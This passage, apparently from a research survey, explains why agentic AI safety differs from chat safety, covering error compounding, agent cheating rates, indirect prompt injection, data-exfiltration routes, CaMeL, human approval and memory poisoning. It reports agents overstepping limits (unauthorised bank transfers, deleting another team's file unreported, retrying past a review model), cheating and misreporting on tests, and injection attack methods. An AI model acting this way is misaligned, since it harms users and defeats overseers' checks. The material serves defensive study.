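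In another experiment, the loop changed the agent's plan instead of its text. An agent with simulated banking tools had to pay a bill, but the payment failed because the account held too little money. The agent then moved money from another account without asking the user. A test that ended with the first payment attempt would have recorded an acceptable action and missed the transfer.

Pan and colleagues used simulated tools and automatic judges, and the models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those details. An agent that keeps trying until something works will try things it wouldn't have tried first, and a fixed set of prompts tests only first attempts. Pan and colleagues recommended that testers run more rounds of feedback and deliberately include unusual events, such as failed payments.

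### A 0.1% error rate over 500 steps

Even if every step were as safe as a reply in a chat test, a long task would still be riskier than a single reply. Let $h_t$ be the chance of a serious error at step $t$, given that there has been none so far. The chance of at least one in $n$ steps is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - h_t)$$

With $h_t = 0.001$ at every step and $n = 500$, the probability of at least one serious error is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. An error rate that looks excellent in a chat test would therefore spoil about two in five tasks of this length. Reducing that to 10% would require an error rate of about 0.02% per step, or one in 4,700. To be 95% confident of that rate, a tester would need about 14,000 replies in a row without a serious error.

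The calculation treats the steps as independent, but each step depends on what the earlier ones wrote. Suppose first that the average rate over the whole run really is 0.1%, so that a run has 0.5 serious errors on average. If errors come in bursts of five, only about one run in ten has any. If no run ever has more than one, half of all runs have an error, which is the highest share that any pattern of dependence can produce at this average rate.

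The chance of at least one serious error can be higher if the average error rate is wrong, which a test on fresh prompts would not reveal. An agent that misreads a file early on will build on the mistake, which stays in its context. A web page it reads may also contain instructions from a stranger. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and climbs steadily to 0.5% by the last step, the chance of at least one serious error is about 78%.

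Other features of the loop lower the chance of a serious error. Tools return error messages, and an agent can often correct itself before it does any harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe models that begin a harmful task and then refuse to continue. An agent that stops before the last step may have done little damage, whereas a chat model may have already displayed the dangerous information. The scaffold can also intercept a bad action. When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results, the models attempted such calls about as often as before, but the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. If such checks caught half of the errors in the 500-step example, the chance of a serious one would fall from 39% to 22%.

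Separate runs may not be independent either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages that July, although they were meant to be isolated from one another.

The 39% is therefore a reference point, not a forecast. To get the real figure, testers have to measure it by running the agent through whole tasks.

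### How often current agents cheat

Several groups now do this for cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent has to free up storage space shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, so its text could have looked fine.

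The highest cheating rate among the models was nearly 80 times the lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan's results also give a little evidence for the older kind of test. The tracker measures how often people can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, and GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon rank in the same order on both of those tests as on cheating. A developer that is careful about weapons may also be careful about cheating. But the gaps differ in size, with Neon's rate four times Astra's on the chemical test and ten times on cheating. Three models, two of them from one company, are also too few to establish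 a pattern.

A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks may not hold on another. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reported an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% excluding passes that involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Every model but one cheated. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark.

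Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same tendency in its own cybersecurity tests. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a second model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning, and looked for actions that broke the rules. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor misses some cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated, and when testers asked about it afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took those actions, so a grader who read only the concerns would have given it a good mark.

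Most of this cheating is petty, but the title of a news report by Cawley (2026) gives the reason to take it seriously: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The Anthropic experiment from November 2025 supports this claim, since a model that had learned to cheat on code went on to sabotage. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training also developed more serious misbehaviour. These results make a high score on the tracker hard to dismiss as a quirk of the test, though they don't mean that every high-scoring model would do worse things elsewhere.

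### Can agentic training close the gap?

Kumar and colleagues suggest that refusal training mostly uses short prompts and contains few browser tasks, so a browser agent works in conditions that its safety training rarely covered. Machine-learning systems often do worse in unfamiliar conditions. If this explains the gap, developers can close it by including agentic tasks in training.

The best evidence for this comes from the same Anthropic experiment that exposed the problem. When the researchers made the safety training more diverse, instead of relying on standard chat prompts, it worked on agentic tasks too. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Presumably it no longer learned to associate cheating with being a system that breaks rules.

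Gray Swan's results also fit the optimistic reading. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs is still a language model in a loop, so adding the loop doesn't inevitably cause high rates of cheating. Because Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, the best models can't have memorized them and must be applying something more general. The tracker doesn't show what the developers of those models did differently, and more agentic safety training is only one possible explanation.

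Instructions help too, but less reliably. In Kouremetis's audit, the strictest warning cut cheating from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Safety reminders reduced unsafe calls in every model that Gupta and colleagues tested, but even with the reminders, Qwen made such calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

Agentic training can also make models less safe. The model in the 2025 experiment learned to cheat because its agentic training tasks rewarded cheating. Developers use long tasks with automatic scoring to make agents more capable, and a model can learn the wrong behaviour from any flaw in the scoring. Covering more situations in training helps only if the training rewards the right behaviour.

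On the evidence so far, missing coverage is probably the main reason for the refusal gap. That is good news for developers, but the test-transfer assumption still fails, because only tests on agents could show that the gap had closed. Developers also can't assume that results from one agent test will hold on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the harmful tasks in the main AgentHarm test, but only 57.6% in *SafeArena* (2025), which tests web agents on a different set of harmful tasks.

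## Tool use: when output causes actions and input comes from strangers

The agents in those tests acted through tool calls. Suppose a user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has arrived. The answer isn't in the model's weights, so the assistant needs a tool that reads the inbox. A single call to that tool can break the assumptions that output is inert and that input is trusted.

### One tool call, step by step

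1. The scaffold sends the model the user's question and a description of each tool, which gives its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. The model returns a short piece of structured text, such as `{"tool": "list_emails", "unread": true}`.
2. A parser in the scaffold finds the tool call and checks that the tool exists and the arguments have the right form.
3. The scaffold decides whether to allow the call. It can apply a fixed rule, ask the user or consult a second model.
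4. Ordinary code runs the tool with the user's login. The mail server receives the same kind of request it would get if the user had opened the inbox.
5. The scaffold adds the result, here the text of every unread email, to the context for the next call.

The inert-output assumption fails at step 4. The mail server acts on the model's text before any person has read it, unless the scaffold asks the user first. Listing emails does little harm, but deletions and bank transfers are carried out the same way. The user can look at the logs afterwards, but Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that these are usually too long and complex for people to check.

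The assumption that input can be trusted fails at step 5, because the context now contains both the user's request and text that could have come from anyone who knows the user's email address.

Even a refusal at step 3 comes back to the model as text, and the model may try to get around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this with Auto-review, a feature of Codex in which a second model reviews risky commands. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the reviewer in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

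### From a text browser to a market in tools

The assumption that input could be trusted failed before the assumption that output did not cause actions. In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions using a text-only web browser. It could send search queries, follow links and quote passages. These actions had very little effect on the world, but the pages it read came from strangers.

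ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, let outside companies connect their services to the chatbot. A user could then ask it to search for flights or fill a grocery basket, so its output could now trigger actions in those services. By May, the plugins had joined a growing list of products that attackers could use to steal data (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

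In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. A company can write one connector, and any compatible agent can use it. Before MCP, a product's developer usually chose its tools and could consider how they worked together. Willison complains that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and no vendor can protect a combination it has never seen. Whoever writes the connector also writes the tool descriptions, so a stranger's text can enter the context before the agent calls any tool.

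### Instructions hidden in data

A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its user or developer didn't give. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text where an agent will read it rather than sending it to the model directly. Greshake and colleagues studied this systematically in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. They argued that language models inside applications were no longer "stand-alone units with controlled input-output channels", which is close to saying that the closed-boundary assumption had failed too.

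Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, and if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people and reach every agent that summarizes one of those inboxes. If the agent saves the instructions to its memory, they can also reappear in a later session.

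The weakness follows from the definition of the model. Let $u$ be the user's request and $o$ the result of a tool. The next output comes from

$$y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid u + o)$$

where the plus sign again means joining texts end to end. The function has one input, and nothing in its form treats $o$ differently from $u$. Developers put markers around each part and train the model to give the user's words priority. This helps a good deal, but the markers are just more tokens. The priority is a tendency the model has learned, and the right text may overcome it.

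Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which someone types a command into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command first and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as part of the command. This fix doesn't work for a language model because it receives instructions and data through the same input.

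Developers can't simply train models to ignore every instruction in a tool's result, because users often want an agent to follow such instructions, for example when they ask it to install a program by following the program's guide. AgentDyn, one of the tests used in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores them all will fail some of its tasks. Whether a sentence is data or a command depends partly on what the user meant, so a marker around the text can't settle it.

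### How often the attacks work

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a standard way to measure this, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it, the agent works in simulated email, banking, travel and team-chat accounts, and the hostile text sits where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as transferring money or sending a message. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a normal request, because an agent that couldn't achieve the goal anyway would otherwise look secure.

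The 2024 version described its own attacks as relatively simple. Fixed attacks also go out of date quickly, and defences that stopped every attack in one test have later failed against attackers who adapted to them. Dziemian and colleagues therefore ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, sponsored by AISI and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email got the agent to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

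About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action, because an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's reply also met the requirements for concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met those requirements in roughly half of those cases. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed would therefore succeed against it about twice as often as the 8.5% rate suggests.

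In other respects the competition made the attackers' job easier than it would be in practice, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn, and most of the models ran without their usual reasoning.

Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks that had worked on one model worked on others. The 44 attacks in their sample that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks found on weaker ones can therefore badly overestimate its security.

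The number of injection attempts matters as much as the choice of model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and its later *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report results from Gray Swan's benchmark. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The table also includes OpenAI's results for two of its own models.

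| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
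| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had been independent, with a 4.7% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates are lower, especially at a hundred, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are almost impossible. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate from about one in twenty to nearly two in three.

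Newer models do much better. In OpenAI's own automated test, the failure rate on indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about eighteenfold, while on Gray Swan's attacks it fell only about threefold between Sol and Astra. The two tests count failures differently. OpenAI also trains its models against attacks from the same automated system it uses in its test, so the test probably understates how often they fail.

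Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when an automatic check reviewed each tool call. Without the check, the Claude models failed in 0.09% of runs, so almost all of their resistance came from the models themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, failed in 5.83% of runs with Auto-review and 19.03% without it.

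No attack succeeded in any of the 72 scenarios, which is a very good result but doesn't prove immunity. The attackers had optimized their texts against an older model, Opus 4.7, and repeating each scenario ten times provides little evidence about scenarios that weren't tested. At 95% confidence, up to 4% of scenarios of this kind could still be vulnerable.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, shows how much failure rates depend on the test. It hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. No attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in Trajectory Labs' test or in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, but in *FrontierBreach* it failed in 10.0% of cases, as did Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra failed in 7.6%, Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.4% and Grok 4.5 in 91.4%. PromptArmor sells security services and benefits from high failure rates, just as Anthropic benefits from low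 ones, but PromptArmor also had the advantage of being free to look for attacks that still work.

Progress has not been steady. In *FrontierBreach*, where lower is better, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 50.0% and the older Kimi K3 scored 31.4%. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections, and criticized Anthropic for reporting this under a reassuring headline. Anthropic says the next version, Fable 5.1, is its most robust model on an external benchmark.

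An attack can also do damage without reaching its goal. *INFUSE* (2026) counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, averaged over many models. It also found that GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the user's tasks fell from 77.5% to 62.6% when the environment contained an injection.

### Willison's rule

Willison doesn't think rates like these can settle the matter. In web security, he says, blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. He proposes a rule about the system instead of the model. An agent should never combine three things:

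- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads hostile content telling it to take that data, and has a way to send it out. If the developer has actually removed one of these conditions, the theft fails even when the injection works perfectly. This argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the model's resistance, so it is much easier to trust than a benchmark score.

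But people want assistants that combine all three. An agent that reads and answers email has private data, strangers' text and an outgoing channel. Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the outgoing channel is usually the easiest of the three to restrict. He praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's network requests, because it relies on fixed rules that injected text can't override. Injected text can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong.

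Stopping data from leaving is harder than it sounds. A request for an image can carry data in its address. The web tool in Claude's chat product could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and links found on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, showed that the choice of links could carry a message. He recovered a user's name, home city and employer this way before Anthropic stopped allowing links found on pages. In another case, a list of approved sites for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, included one where an attacker could have their own account.

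The rule also covers only data theft. In the scenario with the contract deadline, the user misses the deadline even though no data leave the inbox. An agent that can delete files or spend money needs further limits, even if it has no access to private data. Willison has moved in this direction. In August 2026 he said he wanted to find practical ways to run agents without any data or tools that someone could misuse to cause harm.

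### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to keep all three capabilities by controlling how they interact. It uses two models. One reads the user's request and writes a plan, but never sees any untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Dana's latest email. The planning model writes a short program, roughly like this:

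```
email   = latest_email(sender="Dana")
address = extract(email, "email address")
report  = get_file("quarterly report")
send(report, to=address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. At the second line, it asks the other model to find an address in the email and stores the answer as `address`. If Dana's email contains the sentence "also delete all files", that sentence can at most make `address` wrong. It can't add a fifth line, because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the email.

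A wrong address would still be enough for an attacker to steal the report. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. The policy might allow a file to go only to people who already have access to it, and require the user's consent for anything else. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, this control is finer than a sandbox's. A sandbox that permits email will also permit an email containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL can permit or block each message based on where its contents came from.

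In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This modest gap would probably be wider on tasks where the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do next, such as "deal with whatever Dana is asking for", because a planner that can't read the email has little information to plan from. AgentDyn contains more tasks of this kind than AgentDojo does.

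The guarantee covers which tool calls the program can make and where labelled data can go, provided that the interpreter has no bugs and the policy is right. It doesn't cover the content of the text, so some prompt injections can still succeed. If the user asks for a summary of an email and the email misleads the reading model, the summary will be false, and a user who acts on it is in the same position as someone who acts on an oracle's answer.

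Some indirect leaks also remain. If a plan repeats a web request once for every item on a private list, whoever runs the website can count the items. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that plans are written in a restricted form of Python, a language whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. It points to earlier research languages that check information flow before a program runs.

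CaMeL restores the trusted-input assumption for one of its two models by controlling what that model reads. It doesn't make the model better at telling commands from data. Someone still has to write the policies, and under a cautious policy the system will often have to ask the user.

### Asking a person first

Asking the user to approve each action is the most direct way to restore human review of a model's output before it takes effect. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code used to require approval by default for every file write and every command. A careful user would have had much the same protection as with Karnofsky's tool AI.

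Users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber gives an earlier figure of 93%, also from Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". The percentages alone don't show that users were careless, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, one request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a model trained to spot harmful actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

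The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the decline over the session is what one would expect from habit, and low stakes alone wouldn't easily explain it. Human review looks worse beside the classifier than it does in the headline figure, because humans blocked only 6 commands that the classifier had let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, against 937 for the classifier alone.

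Many users had already chosen not to approve every action themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. The pressure Gwern described to remove humans from the loop came from the users the checks were supposed to protect.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default on most individual and team plans. The classifier reviews each tool call before the call runs, and a separate check scans incoming text for injections and adds a warning to the context when it finds one. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He is less convinced that it protects against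 deliberate attacks, and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. A program's setup guide could include an instruction to install a malicious second program that looks necessary, and he doesn't see how any such check would recognize it. The tool call would look normal, and the harm would come from what the installed program does when it runs.

People sometimes review carefully. When Claude Code shows users a whole plan instead of a single command, they reject it 39% of the time. Plans are closer to the strategic choices that Drexler wanted to leave to people, and users see far fewer plans than commands. OpenAI's approach also asks users less often. Its agents have a written policy on when to stop for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. In difficult simulated office tasks, this policy cut unauthorized transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%, and by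 GPT-6 Astra from 6.8% to 4.3%. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The model also decides when the policy applies, using the same context it uses for everything else, including any text strangers have put there.

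## Memory: when earlier calls shape later ones

An agent that saves part of a hostile email to a file can read it again weeks later, during an unrelated task. People want memory because harmless text can return in the same way. For example, once an assistant has stored a user's allergy, the user doesn't need to mention it again.

Memory here means anything that one call leaves behind and that can enter the input of a later call. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe it with a store $M$, a rule $W$ that writes to the store and a rule $R$ that selects from it. Let $u$ be the input in one session and $u'$ the input in a later one. Then

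$$M' = M \cup W(u, M), \qquad y' \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid u' + R(u', M'))$$

Each call is still stateless, but the later reply $y'$ can depend on $u$ through the store. Restarting the model clears its context but leaves $M'$ unchanged. The reset assumption therefore holds only if someone also empties the store or restores its earlier contents.

### What an agent can carry forward

| Form of memory | What it carries forward | What tends to go missing |
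|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Every message and tool result in the session, word for word | All of it, once the session ends |
| Compaction summary | A short account of the session so far | Details, and sometimes any sign that it is a summary |
| Retrieved notes | Stored passages that resemble the new request | Relevant passages in different words |
| Files the agent writes | Plans, procedures and instructions for later sessions | Anything the agent didn't write down |
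| Stored facts about the user | Preferences and personal details, across separate chats | The circumstances in which the user mentioned them |

Products differ in how they write memories and select which ones to use. Pulipaka and colleagues report that the model in ChatGPT saves a fact by calling a memory tool, and every saved fact then goes into the input of later chats. Claude uses model-written summaries of past conversations. Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to their own products, runs a separate process that monitors the conversation and selects what to save. Mem0 later retrieves the stored facts closest in meaning to the user's new question.

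### One memory, from writing to use

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) borrows its design from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. The context window serves as the fast memory. It contains fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can rewrite through tool calls, and a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. A database of all past messages and an archive for longer texts are kept outside the window.

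Suppose a user who is planning a dinner mentions a nut allergy.

1. The scaffold adds the message to the queue and saves a copy in the database.
2. When the conversation fills, say, 70% of the window, the scaffold inserts a warning that older messages will soon be gone. The model responds with a tool call that adds "allergic to nuts" to the block of notes.
3. When the window is full, the scaffold removes perhaps half of the messages, and the model writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The user's original sentence is now only in the database.
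4. A month later, the user asks for a birthday cake recipe. The notes are part of every input, so the model receives the line about nuts along with the question and returns a recipe without almonds.

If the model hadn't written the note in step 2, the recipe would depend on whether the model searched the database first, and a question about cake gives it little reason to search for allergies.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when its input contained a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% when MemGPT let it search the full record. The difference partly reflects how much the summary left out, but it explains why developers add memory.

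*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on people's own machines and stores its memory as ordinary text files. The agent's personality, its operating instructions and a profile of its user go into the input on every turn. MEMORY.md holds long-term facts, daily logs hold running notes, and a search tool finds passages in them. Shortly before compaction, the scaffold prompts the model to save anything important. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions, so one tool call can change the text that every later turn starts from.

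*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a saved note causing harm in a system of this kind. A developer asks for a script that checks whether a service is working. The agent writes the script and saves a note about the workflow. In a later session, the developer asks for the health check, and the agent finds its note, follows it and exposes the service's credentials. Nobody attacked the agent; its own note put a ready-made procedure into the model's later input.

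### What new sessions kept and lost in "Agents of Chaos"

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, unrestricted use of the command line, and access to Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The study describes eleven main cases and five more in which an attack failed or something unexpected happened.

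Several cases test the reset assumption. In one, an agent called Ash had become suspicious of a researcher who kept asking for other people's information. When the researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash compared the account numbers and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The new session contained none of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and personality, and accepted a new name and a new administrator.

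In this case, the fresh start made the attack possible. The suspicion existed only in the first channel's transcript, so it didn't carry over to the second session, where the deletions were permanent.

In another case, Ash's memory file carried a harmful link into later calls. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in the file. The document was on a web page the researcher could still edit. Later edits told Ash to do things its owner had never asked for, and it refused about half the time. The researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It removed members from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked, which shows that one agent's notes can become another's input.

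Clearing Ash's context would not have removed the link from its memory file. Even an owner who checked the file would have found only a web address, which stayed the same while the text at that address changed. An owner who wants to know what stored memory will add to the model's input has to read the linked pages too.

In a third case, an agent adopted a rule that it may never have stored. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received the same request to move a file, and only Mira complied. After Doug warned that the request looked like manipulation, Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers searched Mira's memory files and found no record of the new rule. Unless some other text carried the rule forward, the next session would have started without it.

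In another case from the study, a researcher asked an agent to remember all their conversations. The agent created a file that grew with every exchange and didn't tell its owner. The researcher then sent ten emails with large attachments, and the email server stopped working. The attachments caused the failure, so the case is only weak evidence that growing memory files are dangerous.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures. They did not estimate how often failures occur or record every failed attack. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. An owner who follows that advice would be less exposed to the impostor. But the problem doesn't depend on Discord, because any agent that carries only some information from one session to the next can lose a warning and keep a bad instruction.

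### How often false memories take hold

Pulipaka and colleagues measured deliberate corruption of an assistant's memory. In their tests, an attacker controls a document that the user shows to the assistant, and tries to make the assistant store a false fact about the user, such as that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attacker has no access to the memory store and takes no part in later conversations.

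For the attack to work, the assistant must store the false fact, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. The table gives results for facts meant to change what an agent does, in systems where the model manages its own memory. The last two columns count only sessions in which the false fact was in the model's input.

| Model | Stored the false fact | Acted on it in a related task | Acted on it in an unrelated task |
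|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 80% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best mainly because it rarely stored the false fact. Once the fact was in its input, the model acted on it in most related tasks. This makes sense if a stored preference looks like any other preference. By the time the model reads it, the suspicious document it came from is no longer in the input, and following the preference looks the same as serving the user.

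Relevance also affects retrieval. When a separate model chose which memories to load, it selected the false one in 94% to 98% of related tasks and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. With this filter, the complete attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Products that load every memory into every chat don't have this filter.

These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones resist ordinary prompt injections better, so the storage rates may have fallen. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked in both cases. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results confirm that real products are vulnerable but don't show how often such attacks succeed in general.

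The defences worked unevenly. For facts about preferences and opinions, extra instructions against storing anything from outside documents cut Kimi's storage rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack designed around those instructions raised it back up to 64.6%. A defence that also put markers around outside text kept Kimi's rate at about 3% even against an adapted attack, but left DeepSeek's at 56%. Developers therefore have to test a defence on each model they use it with.

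### Drift without an attacker

Memory can also make an agent less safe when nobody is attacking it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that counting errors over time measures this poorly. They ran an email agent on messages from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's unsafe replies accumulated with or without memory, partly because the incoming email became more sensitive as the company got into trouble.

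They therefore kept the test questions fixed and varied only the memory. They filled the store with the first 200 interactions of a simulated office, froze it and asked 40 questions. Then they repeated this with 400 interactions, and so on. Let $T$ be the set of questions, and let $U(x,\ell)$ be 1 if memory caused an unsafe reply to question $x$ after $\ell$ interactions, and 0 otherwise. The rate is

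$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} U(x,\ell)$$

A reply counted only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content matched something in the store.

Across eight memory designs, the rate usually rose as the store grew. It reached 30% to 50% for designs that search the whole history for similar text, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that keeps only the most recent messages. Shuffling the order of the interactions didn't remove the trend, so the main cause seems to be the amount of stored material that a question can retrieve.

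The individual errors are ordinary. In one, a student named Michael Johnson asked about graduating and got a reply based on Michelle Johnston's record. In another, a summary combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for all European staff, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. No source email contained that figure or supported the promise. A user who checked only the summary would have found nothing obviously wrong.

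These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble for at least one design. Randomly chosen questions gave lower rates with the same upward trend. The definition of "unsafe" was also broad enough to include a reply that gave a student the approval date of her own graduation application, which she might well have found helpful.

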